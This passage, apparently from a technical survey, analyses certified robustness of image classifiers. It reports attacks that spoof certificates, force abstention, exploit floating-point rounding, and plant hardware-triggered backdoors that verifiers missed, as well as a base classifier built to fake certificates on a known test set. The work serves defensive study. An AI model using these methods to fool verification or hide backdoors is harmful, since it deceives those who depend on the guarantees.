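The recipient of an input can still conclude that no attack changed the system's answer, provided they can assume a limit on how much an attacker could have changed the input. Suppose the system receives x and certifies a radius R, and any attacker changed the original input x₀ by at most ε, where ε is smaller than R. Distance is the same in both directions, so x₀ lies inside the certified ball around x, and therefore F(x₀) = F(x). The recipient doesn't need to see x₀ or know whether an attack took place. The answer may still be wrong, because the model may have misclassified x₀ too.

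The table applies the argument to the four-pixel image, with a recipient who assumes ε is 0.05. In each row, the attacker moves the image in the worst direction, which raises the score by 10 per unit of length.

| Length of the actual change | Score | Prediction | Radius at the received image | Recipient's conclusion about the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8 | dark | 0.08 | "dark", true |
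| 0.02 | −0.6 | dark | 0.06 | "dark", true |
| 0.05 | −0.3 | dark | 0.03 | none, since 0.03 is below ε |
| 0.10 | +0.2 | light | 0.02 | none, since 0.02 is below ε |
| 0.20 | +1.2 | light | 0.12 | "light", false |

The conclusion is false only in the last row, where the attacker has exceeded the assumed limit. A change of 0.10 also exceeds the limit, but it leaves the image so close to the boundary that the recipient draws no conclusion. An attack that changes the prediction has to move the input by at least the radius that the recipient then computes. A radius of 0.12 therefore proves that any attack that changed the prediction moved the input by at least 0.12. Whether that rules out such an attack depends on what attackers can do, which the certificate doesn't show.

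A change of 0.05 stays within the limit and does not alter the prediction, but it prevents the recipient from confirming the prediction. An original input is sure to keep a radius above ε after any change of up to ε only if its true radius is more than 2ε. Here the true radius is 0.08, which is less than the 0.10 required.

A system can apply the argument by answering only when R exceeds ε and declining otherwise. An attacker limited to ε can then turn an answer into a refusal, but not into a different answer. Cullen and colleagues call this property global robustness, and some Lipschitz-bounded networks are designed to have it, using an extra output for "no answer".

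If an attacker alters an image with certified radius R₁ for one class, and the altered image has certified radius R₂ for another, the two certified balls cannot overlap, so the attacker must have moved the image by at least R₁ + R₂. In the last row of the table, this minimum is 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.20, which equals the distance moved because the boundary is flat and the attacker took the shortest route.

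### Spoofed certificates

A spoofed certificate is a valid certificate, often with a large radius, for a wrong class that an attacker has induced. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) introduced the idea in *Breaking certified defenses*. Their Shadow Attack looks for smooth changes, mostly in brightness, that have a large l_2 norm but are inconspicuous, and that move the image well into the region of a wrong class. In one example, a smoothed classifier mislabelled an altered photograph with a radius of 0.24, while the unaltered photograph had a radius of 0.13.

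They attacked the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues at several noise levels and compared the average radii:

| Images and noise level | Average radius, unaltered images | Average radius, spoofed images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
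| ImageNet, σ = 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10 the spoofed radii were larger than the genuine ones at every noise level, so a filter that rejected images with small radii would have rejected more genuine images than spoofed ones. On ImageNet the spoofed radii were about equal to the genuine ones at the lowest noise level and clearly smaller at the other two. To save computing time, Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes for each ImageNet photograph, so trying more classes might have found larger radii.

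Spoofing also worked on networks trained with bound propagation, where the certificate is a yes or no at a fixed l_infinity budget. At a budget of 8 grey levels, nine small CIFAR-10 networks correctly classified and certified an average of 28% of unaltered images, but misclassified and certified 33% of the spoofed ones. At 2 grey levels, the figures were 42% and 46%. The problem is not specific to smoothing or to the l_2 norm.

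These certificates were all true. Ghiasi and colleagues describe a certificate as a guarantee that the received image is not an adversarial example within the stated distance, and these images were not, because the attacker had changed them by more than that distance.

The Shadow Attack needed very large perturbations. In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (AAAI 2026), Vo, Haq and colleagues asked whether smaller ones would work. Their attack, GhostCert, concentrates the change in the parts of the image that most influence the classifier and follows the outlines of objects. They tested three smoothed systems: a single network, an ensemble of three networks, and DensePure, which removes the noise with a diffusion model before a transformer classifies the image. For each model and noise level, they took 100 ImageNet photographs that the model classified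 correctly and allowed l_2 perturbations of length 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10.

At σ = 0.25, GhostCert caused the ensemble to misclassify nearly all photographs, compared with about 40% for the Shadow Attack. When the certificate had to be for a wrong class chosen in advance, GhostCert succeeded for over 80% of photographs and the Shadow Attack for just over 20%. DensePure was the most resistant, with attack success at σ = 0.25 ranging from 30% to 100% depending on the perturbation allowed. For the single network, the spoofed radii were close to or larger than those of the original photographs. For the ensemble at σ = 1, the spoofed radii were all smaller than the originals, so stronger noise did limit the size of the spoofed certificates there.

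One photograph had a radius of 0.40 before the attack. A perturbation of length 4 gave it a radius of 1.23 for a wrong class, whereas the Shadow Attack needed a length of 13.28 to reach 1.14. By the argument above, no attack could have moved the photograph between those two certified results with a perturbation shorter than 0.40 + 1.23 = 1.63. A second example also ended at 1.23, which is the ceiling for 1,000 noisy copies at σ = 0.5, so every noisy copy was probably classified as the wrong class. A recipient who assumed that attackers use perturbations no longer than 1.0 would have accepted both images.

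It is less clear how visible the changes are. Vo and colleagues showed paid online workers pairs of altered images, one from GhostCert and one from Shadow Attack. The workers judged the GhostCert image more natural in 74% of comparisons at length 2 and 62% at length 10, but they did not compare the altered images with the original photographs. Vo and colleagues agree that the certificates remain valid, and conclude that users should be cautious about treating a large radius as a sign that the label is correct.

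### Forced abstention

An attacker may also benefit from making a smoothed classifier abstain, which it does when the vote is too close. For everyday predictions, Cohen and colleagues use a procedure that needs less computation than certification, often with only 100 or 1,000 noisy copies of the input. It returns the leading class only if a statistical test shows that the lead over the runner-up is unlikely to be due to chance. With 1,000 copies, two classes and α = 0.001, the leading class needs about 553 votes.

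Abstention is uncommon on ordinary photographs. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, the procedure abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. But Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker can force abstention with a perturbation slightly shorter than the certified radius. In the earlier example, with σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and a radius of 1.163, the correct class still leads after a perturbation of length 1.15, but its guaranteed share of the vote is only 51%. If its share falls that low, it gets about 510 votes from 1,000 copies, and the procedure almost always abstains. The certificate remains valid because it concerns the class that would win with unlimited samples.

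Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a radius within which the leading class keeps a chosen lead. In this example, requiring a 60% share reduces the radius by about a tenth, to 0.5 × (Φ⁻¹(0.99) − Φ⁻¹(0.6)), or about 1.04. At that share, a classifier predicting from 1,000 copies would abstain only about once in a thousand attempts. The certified radii that researchers normally publish do not include this protection against forced abstention.

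Vo and colleagues counted abstentions when they attacked the single network and aimed for a chosen wrong class. At σ = 0.5, GhostCert perturbations of length 2 caused abstention on 84% of photographs, and those of length 8 on 38%. At the other two noise levels, perturbations of length 2 caused abstention on only 8%. Vo and colleagues attribute the high rates to perturbations long enough to reach a boundary but too short to reach a region where the wrong class gets a certificate. These attacks do not directly test Cohen and colleagues' warning, because even a length of 2 exceeds the largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify at σ = 0.5.

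How much an abstention matters depends on the system. A photo archive can send the image to a person for review, but a vehicle has no time for that when it may need to brake.

### Sampling errors

The arguments so far assume that the computed radius is no larger than the true one. For smoothing, this assumption can fail by chance. With α = 0.001, certifying 10,000 images produces at most ten invalid radii on average. The actual number is probably lower, because the formula usually understates the true radius.

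The failure probability applies to a single run of the certification procedure. Someone who certifies the same image 100 times with fresh noise and keeps the largest radius has up to a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.999^100) of keeping an invalid one. Each ordinary prediction also has a chance of at most α of returning a class other than the smoothed classifier's true prediction. An attacker who can submit the same image thousands of times may eventually get such an answer, even inside a valid radius.

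### Rounding errors

The proofs behind certificates use real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, about seven in the common 32-bit format. In that format, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the computer rounds the 1 away before it subtracts. Rounding can affect both the network and the program that computes the radius.

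Jin and colleagues looked for adversarial examples inside computed radii. They began with linear classifiers, whose radius formula is exact, so a search should never succeed. On randomly generated classifiers, their search succeeded about 50% of the time. Rounding in the measured length of the perturbation caused some of these successes. When they replaced that length with a guaranteed upper bound, the success rate dropped to about 5%. For linear classifiers trained on handwritten digits, the highest success rate was 23% with the measured length and 0.16% with the upper bound.

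The tests on neural networks used only the more lenient measurement. A verifier based on mixed-integer programming, an exact optimisation technique, wrongly confirmed 1,531 of 9,671 radii for an ordinarily trained digit network. The bound-propagation verifier β-CROWN wrongly confirmed 53 of 2,078 for a very small one. With randomized smoothing, the search succeeded on up to 21% of digit images.

Most of these violations matter little in practice, because the adversarial examples lie at the edge of the radius. In one case the rounding error was in the 13th decimal place. But Jin and colleagues show that subtracting a fixed safety margin from every radius would not be safe for all models. Using extreme weights and inputs, they built a linear classifier whose computed radius was too large by about 1,000. They propose interval arithmetic instead, which replaces each number with a range guaranteed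 to contain the exact value. The certifier then reports the lower end of the final range. For the random linear classifiers, this reduced the attack success rate to zero under both measurements.

A more serious weakness of smoothing is that adding noise to a number in floating-point arithmetic can leave a trace of the original. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built a base classifier that checks whether a noisy value could have come from a pixel with the value 210/255, or about 0.82. It always answers yes for noisy copies of that pixel, but only 46% of the time for noisy copies of a black pixel. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, the standard procedure certifies a radius of at least 1.26 around 0.82. The black pixel is within that radius, at a distance of 0.82, but gets the other prediction. The smoothing theorem relies on the noise distributions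 around nearby inputs overlapping heavily, but in floating-point arithmetic the values that can arise from two similar images may hardly overlap.

Voráček and Hein extended this to whole images. One such classifier had 100% certified accuracy at a radius of 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images sorted into two classes, although every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest company could use this to fake certificates on a test set it knows in advance, a risk they compare to carmakers whose cars detected emissions tests. Their corrected procedure gave nearly the same certificates as the standard one for the ordinary classifiers they tested, and it adds almost no computing time for images stored in 256 levels, so there is little reason not to use it.

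### Certificates for the network that actually runs

Even an error-free certifier can issue a false certificate if it assumes exact arithmetic, because the computer running the network rounds its calculations. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a formally verified certifier that works in exact arithmetic and found false certificates for each of three ordinarily trained image networks. Lipschitz certificates are usually conservative, but in these cases not by enough to absorb the rounding. The false certificates occurred only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, the largest of which is some 2,000 times smaller than one grey level. At the radii normally used for these networks, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141, a search over ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificates.

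The result changed when the attacker was allowed to set the weights. Murray added large constants inside the networks that cancel out in exact arithmetic but leave rounding errors on a computer. The digit network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of them, or 0.25%, the search found another image within that radius that the network classified differently. On the other two networks, 2.5% and 7.9% of certificates were false. These are minimum figures, because the search can miss counterexamples. Rounding therefore looks like a real concern for anyone who certifies a network from an untrusted supplier, but a minor one for developers who certify their own networks at ordinary radii.

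Murray also proposes a repair, which computes the most that rounding could shift the network's scores anywhere in the ball and requires the margin to cover that shift as well. In 32-bit arithmetic, certified accuracy on digits fell only from 95.4% to 95.2%. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 36% to 17%, and additional measurements of the network in higher precision raised it to 28%. In 64-bit arithmetic, the repair did not reduce certified accuracy. In 16-bit arithmetic, which some specialised hardware uses for speed, it certified no images.

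The order of operations can also change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1 gives 1, but the same numbers in the earlier order gave 0. The order in which graphics processors add numbers depends on the hardware, the software and how many images they process together, and it can vary from run to run. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish between theoretical soundness, which concerns the network on paper, and practical soundness, which concerns every output the deployed network could produce. They planted backdoors, triggered by the computing environment rather than the image, in a network that classifies digits. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another, sensitive to the order of addition, scored 98.11% in seven of eight environments and 0.11% in the eighth.

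Szász and colleagues then ran ten verifier configurations on these networks. All ten missed the backdoor that depended on precision, and six missed the one that failed in a single environment. All ten also missed a third, better-hidden backdoor, although none of the eight environments activated it. Szász and colleagues do not offer a verifier that would catch such cases, but they expect that one would have to assume a deterministic environment and follow its precision, rounding rules and order of operations exactly. Murray's method covers standard rounding but not fused operations or code written for particular hardware, so it solves only part of the problem.

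A more direct approach is to verify the program code that runs the network. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict in 11% of cases and a wrong one in 3%, and they could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

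## Why a larger radius is usually read as more security

Suppose that a certifier avoids all of these errors, and that a new method raises the certified radius of an image from 0.25 to 0.5. Researchers usually count this as a gain in security. The argument has three premises:

1. Coverage: a larger certified ball rules out more attacks.
2. Visibility: an attacker who has to leave the ball has to make a larger perturbation, which people or automated checks are more likely to notice.
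3. Cost: a larger perturbation takes the attacker more effort.

In *Double Bubble, Toil and Trouble*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2022) assume that the difficulty of attacking a model is proportional to the size of its certificate, because an attack has to escape both human and machine scrutiny. They conclude that larger certificates are "inherently valuable". But their own method enlarges certificates without making the classifier harder to attack, because, like any tighter proof, it leaves the classifier and its true radius unchanged. They look for a nearby point whose certified ball encloses the ball around the image. If a point 0.1 away has a radius of 0.7, the image is safe up to 0.6, even if its own votes certify only 0.5. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of shrunken photographs, this enlarged more than 80% of the certificates, by 5% on average.

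*Et Tu Certifications*, by largely the same researchers, calls the size of the certified ball a "reliable proxy" for both detectability and the attacker's cost. For detectability it cites *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* by Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), which is odd because that paper describes l_p norms as a poor proxy for what people see. In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues still associate larger certified regions with "more security" but doubt that a larger radius means a higher cost for the attacker.

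### When a larger ball rules out more

A larger certified radius covers more perturbations when both certificates are for the same input and use the same norm. The ball of radius 0.5 contains the ball of radius 0.25, so the larger certificate covers every perturbation that the smaller one does, and many more. If the certificates belong to different models, the models must also be equally accurate.

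Imagine two models tested on the same 100 photographs. Model A classifies 90 correctly, each with a certified l_2 radius of 0.4. Model B classifies only 60 correctly, but each of those has a radius of 0.8. The table shows how many photographs are certain to get the right answer if an attacker may alter all of them:

| Longest perturbation allowed | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 90 | 60 |
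| 0.3 | 90 | 60 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 60 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

B's radii are twice as large, but B guarantees more correct answers only against attackers whose limit is between 0.4 and 0.8. It makes 30 more errors per hundred photographs against weaker attackers, and neither model guarantees anything against stronger ones.

Most systems also receive inputs that nobody has altered. If attackers with a limit of 0.6 alter a share q of the photographs, A is guaranteed to get 90(1 − q) of every hundred right, and B is guaranteed to get 60. B therefore guarantees more only if q is above one third. The real threshold is higher if some of A's answers stay correct under attacks beyond their certified radius.

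*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives a real example of this trade-off. It assumes that all errors are equally serious and that attackers do not favour the weaker model. An ImageNet classifier hardened against attacks was less accurate on ordinary photographs than an undefended one, and was worth using only if attackers altered at least 7.1% of the inputs. A different hardened classifier was never the best choice, whatever share of the inputs was altered. The accuracies on altered inputs were measured using one particular attack, so unlike certified accuracies, they could fall under a stronger attack and change the threshold.

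An attacker may not need a perturbation. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. With random photographs this takes 10 attempts on average against A and 2.5 against B, and the attacker can then submit the same photograph repeatedly. Many of the defences that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed lowered accuracy on unaltered inputs, which made the models more vulnerable to this attack. Goodfellow, a co-author, dissents in the same work, arguing that the number of possible errors matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and reuse them against other models.

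Radii measured in different norms cannot be compared directly, even when the models are equally accurate. Suppose one model certifies the four-pixel image up to 0.15 in l_2, and another certifies it up to 0.10 in l_infinity. Only the l_infinity certificate covers a change of 0.09 to all four pixels, because that change has an l_2 length of 0.18. If a single pixel changes by 0.12, only the l_2 certificate applies. Neither certified region contains the other, so the larger radius does not mean a larger guarantee.

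### Attackers who do not have to stay close

The visibility and cost premises assume an attacker who has a reason to keep the perturbation small. Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers on defences used the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random input and may add a perturbation up to a fixed l_p size. They compared these rules with systems that people have a motive to attack, and sorted the attacks by what the attacker may submit:

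| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, changed so slightly that nobody can tell | None found |
| A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
| Any input that does not look suspicious | A disguised face at a camera that guards are watching |
| Any input that carries a certain payload | Spam or malware |
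| Any input at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

They could not find a compelling case for the first row. Attackers often benefit from being inconspicuous, but if a subtle change fails, they can make a more obvious one or start from a different image. People watching the pirated boxing match want the attack to succeed, so they will put up with a cropped picture or a recording of a television screen.

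Gilmer and colleagues also examined the scenarios that other researchers had offered as motivation. The most common is a stop sign with tiny alterations that make a self-driving car misread it. An attacker could knock the sign over or cover it with a bag instead, which takes no knowledge of machine learning, and the car has to cope with missing signs anyway. A driver who subtly alters a number plate to fool a traffic camera may still face a human reviewer, so a spray that overexposes the photograph would work better. An impostor at a guarded checkpoint needs a disguise that fools the guard as well as the camera. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that unless we know what attackers can do, greater robustness has no clear relationship to security.

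Researchers demonstrated the problem on a well-known digit classifier hardened against l_infinity perturbations of up to 0.3. When they changed only the background of each image, with no limit on the size of the change, the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled it, after a median of six attempts and without access to the model's weights or training data. The changes are obvious, but the digits are still readable. A certificate for this classifier at 0.3 would have remained valid but would not have covered either attack.

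The visibility premise also fails because l_p norms do not measure how noticeable a change is to people. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel looks subtle to a viewer, but for most images it is a large perturbation in every l_p norm. Images at the same l_2 distance from an original can look very similar to it or very different. Whether people notice a change also depends on how long they look and whether they have reason to be suspicious. A larger radius therefore makes attacks easier to notice only if the changes needed to exceed it are visible and somebody is checking.

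Later reviews of attacks outside the laboratory broadly support Gilmer and colleagues. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines publicly documented cases, mostly from a catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. Some of the attacks would not have achieved what a realistic attacker wants, and ordinary security measures could have largely prevented others. In further cases, academics had carried out the attack without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, observe that practitioners remain sceptical of the field despite thousands of papers on vulnerable models. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) states that there is no concrete evidence that a real attacker has ever used gradients to evade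 a network intrusion detector. Simple changes that require no knowledge of the model are more practical for such attackers.

This evidence is limited because undetected attacks leave no record. Zhang and colleagues misled commercial AI systems with slightly altered images, so subtle perturbations can also work against deployed products, although this result does not show that attackers need them.

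### What small-norm robustness is good for

Several researchers accept much of this criticism but still defend work on small perturbations. Goodfellow describes the l_p ball as a "toy game" for basic research rather than a model of real security, and compares it to the fruit fly, which biologists study because it is convenient.

One defence of this research is that robustness to small perturbations is a minimum requirement. An attacker who may change an image in any way that preserves its content may also change it very slightly, so a model that fails against slight changes fails against this attacker too. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* describes this implication as almost certain, but accepts that a model can withstand slight changes and still fail against this attacker. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also treats robustness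 to small perturbations as necessary but not sufficient.

The argument is convincing when the attacker controls the exact pixel values. It is weaker when the attacker can only put stickers on a sign, since the camera may not pick up a change of one or two grey levels. The requirement also applies to the true radius, so a model with a small certified radius may still meet it.

Small perturbations are also useful for finding rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing it, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* points out. A deliberate search for the worst case may find the failure much sooner, and if a determined attacker cannot cause a failure, random events are unlikely to. A certificate is the strongest possible result of such a test, and it also covers accidental perturbations. A larger radius therefore helps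 even if no attacker exists, but only against accidental perturbations that stay within the radius.

Another reason is that researchers can measure progress on small perturbations. To score a classifier on images outside the test set, they need correct labels, and paying people to label every altered image is slow and expensive. If an altered image is close enough to a labelled one, they can copy the label. Goodfellow therefore wants the perturbation limit ε to be as large as possible, provided the true class stays the same, because this tests the classifier on more of the possible inputs. On this view, larger certified radii are better because they cover more inputs with known labels, whether or not people can see the changes.

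Gilmer and colleagues object that the best solutions to the toy problem optimise the l_p measure directly and don't seem to carry over to other kinds of attack. They also argue that so many defences have been broken because the measure is too hard to compute exactly. Certificates avoid that difficulty, but they do not make robustness carry over to other attacks, because each proof covers only its own ball.

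Rando and colleagues still regard the toy problem as largely unsolved after a decade of research. They argue that if the field cannot make progress on carefully defined problems, it has little hope with vaguer ones, such as stopping language models from producing harmful text. These are good reasons to study small perturbations, but none of them depends on what real attackers do, so they do not justify reading a larger radius as more security against those attackers.

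### Attackers who use the certificate

*Et Tu Certifications* tests more directly whether a larger radius makes attacks harder, by giving the attacker access to the certificates. The certificate for the original image shows how far the attacker has to move it before the prediction can change, so the attacker can skip smaller changes. Once the attacker finds an image that gets a wrong label, the certificate for that image shows how far it can move back towards the original and keep the wrong label.

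The experiments used smoothed classifiers for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with σ at 0.5 and 1. The attacker's goal was the smallest perturbation that produced a wrong class with a nonzero certified radius. Cullen and co-workers compared their attack with four standard ones. PGD follows the gradient in repeated steps, and the Carlini–Wagner attack looks for a perturbation that is both short and successful. AutoAttack combines several attacks, and DeepFool steps repeatedly towards an estimate of the nearest boundary. Each cell below gives the share of correctly classified images that the attack succeeded on, followed by the median l_2 length of the successful perturbations:

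| Images and noise level | Certificate-aware | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, σ = 0.5 | 90%, 2.02 | 91%, 2.17 | 93%, 5.46 | 92%, 5.44 | 9%, 14.43 |
| Digits, σ = 1 | 97%, 2.23 | 99%, 2.62 | 95%, 5.36 | 97%, 5.65 | 51%, 17.10 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 91%, 0.83 | 92%, 0.92 | 98%, 3.13 | 94%, 4.00 | 88%, 2.44 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1 | 96%, 1.26 | 99%, 1.46 | 99%, 3.65 | 91%, 5.61 | 98%, 3.42 |
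| ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | 63%, 1.14 | 82%, 2.05 | 53%, 33.22 | – | 56%, 2.89 |
| ImageNet, σ = 1 | 52%, 1.43 | 91%, 3.42 | 56%, 32.42 | – | 71%, 4.98 |

PGD was the closest competitor to the certificate-aware attack. On digits and CIFAR-10, the certificate-aware attack succeeded almost as often as PGD, with median perturbations 7% to 15% shorter. On ImageNet, its median perturbations were about half as long as PGD's, but it succeeded much less often. The medians cover only successful attacks, so part of this difference in length may arise because PGD also succeeded on harder photographs.

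Comparing the attacks on the same photographs avoids this problem. On ImageNet photographs where all the methods succeeded, the certificate-aware attack found the shortest perturbation for 84% at σ = 0.5 and 63% at σ = 1 (the study's text gives 54% for σ = 1). It also needed less computation than PGD, with a median of 4.5 seconds per photograph at σ = 0.5 compared with 51 for PGD. However, PGD and Carlini–Wagner were tuned on only 50 ImageNet photographs.

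The results also partly support the premise that a larger radius forces attackers to make larger changes. On CIFAR-10, doubling σ raised the median PGD perturbation from 0.92 to 1.46, so attackers had to change images more to fool the more heavily smoothed classifier. Using the certificates in the attack lowered the median at the higher σ from 1.46 to 1.26, which cancels a little over a third of that increase. At both noise levels, the median certificate-aware perturbation was 56% longer than the image's certified radius, so for half of the images the attack succeeded on, the true radius was at most 1.56 times the certified one.

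None of these attacks broke a certificate, because the successful perturbations all lay outside the certified balls. The study nevertheless recommends that operators release only the predicted class and keep the radius and vote shares secret. It leaves testing this remedy to future work. Hiding the radius alone would not help, because anyone who knows the vote shares and σ can calculate it. Even a poor estimate of σ can be enough, since in some experiments the attack still found shorter perturbations with an estimate 50% too high. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue for general-purpose AI, lists certificates as an experimental safeguard and their exploitation by attackers as a risk.

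The attacker in these experiments knew σ and could compute gradients of the vote shares, so they could calculate the certificates even if these were kept secret. The comparison therefore measures what attackers gain by using certificates. Publishing the certificates matters only for attackers who can query the system but do not have the model, and the study did not measure how much.

A certified radius is also poorly suited to being kept secret. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* says that a defender should be able to replace hidden information easily after a leak, and that an attacker should not be able to extract it by querying the system. Replacing a certified radius means changing the classifier, because the radius depends on the classifier's weights and noise level. An attacker can learn roughly how far away the boundary is by submitting altered images and watching for a different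 answer. Secrecy also creates a problem for recipients who want to rule out attacks smaller than ε, because they need to know the radius unless the system makes that check for them.

### False assurance or partial protection

In the 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues raise the charge of "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them safer. They worry about what users expect when they hear that robustness is "guaranteed", and about practitioners' lack of clear criteria for judging a certification scheme. A user might easily think the guarantee covers the answer's correctness, or every kind of attack. Cullen and colleagues also present the opposing view, that partial protection is still protection.

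A larger certified radius does mean more security if nothing else changes. Suppose a photo-sharing service replaces its filter for banned images with an equally accurate one that has a certified radius of 0.5, and keeps its human moderators. If the new filter recognises a banned image, attackers can no longer get that image past it with a perturbation smaller than 0.5. Their other options are as difficult as before.

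Usually something else does change. The new filter may be less accurate on ordinary images, as heavily smoothed classifiers are. The service might also employ fewer moderators because the filter is certified. Cropped, redrawn and otherwise heavily altered images, which the certificate never covered, would then get through more often. In that case the certificate would have made the service less secure, even though every guarantee was true.

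Knowing how often operators relax other safeguards in this way requires evidence about their behavior. *Et Tu Certifications* appeals to "likely user expectations" but does not report any study of users. Without such evidence, "security theater" is a reasonable warning about how operators might use certificates, but too strong as a verdict on certification itself.

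## What an l_2 radius covers in other norms and for other kinds of change

Most certificates for large photographs come from smoothing or Lipschitz bounds, so their radius is measured in l_2. Many attacks and test problems use l_infinity budgets, which limit the change to every value to, for example, 2 or 8 grey levels. An l_2 certificate also gives some protection against these attacks, and simple geometry determines how much.

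### Converting a radius from one norm to another

Suppose an image has d values and a certificate covers every perturbation whose l_p size is below r. The certificate then also covers every perturbation whose l_q size is below

r · min(1, d^(1/q − 1/p)).

For an l_2 certificate this gives an l_1 radius of r and an l_infinity radius of r/√d.

For example, in an image with two pixels, the corners of the l_1 diamond of radius 1 lie on the l_2 circle of radius 1, so the whole diamond fits inside the circle. The corners of the l_infinity square of radius 1 are √2, or about 1.41, from the centre, so they lie outside the circle. The square fits only if its radius shrinks to about 0.71.

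If an input has d values, changing every value by s gives a perturbation with an l_2 length of s√d. These perturbations are the corners of an l_infinity cube, and they move further from the centre as d grows, while the faces stay at distance s. The cube therefore fits inside an l_2 ball of radius r only if s is at most r/√d.

This is the largest cube that fits inside the l_2 ball, but a classifier may be safe in a larger one. The four-pixel linear classifier from earlier has an l_2 radius of 0.08, which converts to 0.04 in l_infinity, and its exact l_infinity radius is 0.044. If a linear classifier depends on only one pixel, its l_2 and l_infinity radii are equal, and the conversion understates the l_infinity radius by a factor of √d. We cannot tell these cases apart from the l_2 certificate alone.

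An l_2 radius guarantees an l_infinity radius equal to the l_2 radius divided by the square root of the number of values in the image. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, with a square root of 388, so an l_2 radius of 1.0 guarantees an l_infinity radius of 0.0026, or 0.66 of a grey level. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values, with a square root of 55.4, so an l_2 radius of 0.5 guarantees 2.3 grey levels, which is 3.5 times as large even though the l_2 radius is half the size.

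Image files store whole grey levels, so a guarantee of 0.66 of a level covers no change to a stored image. The l_2 certificate still covers larger changes to fewer values. The table shows how much each value can change when an l_2 length of 1.0 is spread evenly over different numbers of values. Cohen and colleagues give the first four rows to illustrate scale.

| Values changed | Change to each, in grey levels |
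|---|---|
| 1 | 255 |
| 10 | 80 |
| 100 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 8 |
| 65,025 | 1 |
| 150,528 (all) | 0.66 |

A certificate needs an l_2 radius of 12.2 to cover a change of 8 grey levels in every value of the large image. The radius can be at most 3.81σ with 100,000 noisy copies, so σ would have to be at least 3.2, over three times the full range from black to white. The accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier had already dropped to 44% at σ = 1.

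Certification is much easier for small images and small perturbations. On CIFAR-10, covering a change of 2 grey levels requires an l_2 radius of only 0.435. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify l_infinity Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) trained a smoothed classifier for that radius and certified 62.6% of test images at 2 grey levels, more than any other method in their comparison. At 8 grey levels the required radius is 1.74, and Cohen and colleagues had certified at most 14% of CIFAR-10 images even at 1.5.

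### Whether other noise could do better

Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, which suits the round l_2 ball. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other norms, and they were right about l_1. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) found in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* that noise spread evenly over a cube works best against l_1 attacks. At an l_1 radius of 4, smoothing with this noise certified 25% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 14% for an earlier method. For l_infinity, three papers from early 2020 reported largely negative results.

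The easiest to put numbers into is Theorem 1 of Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*. Suppose the smoothing adds independent noise to each of the d values, always from the same symmetric distribution with mean zero, variance σ² and continuous support. Let p_A be at least 1/2 and p_A + p_B at most 1. Then the largest l_p radius that anyone can certify for all base classifiers with these vote shares is at most

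σ / (2√2 · d^(1/2 − 1/p)) × (1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B).

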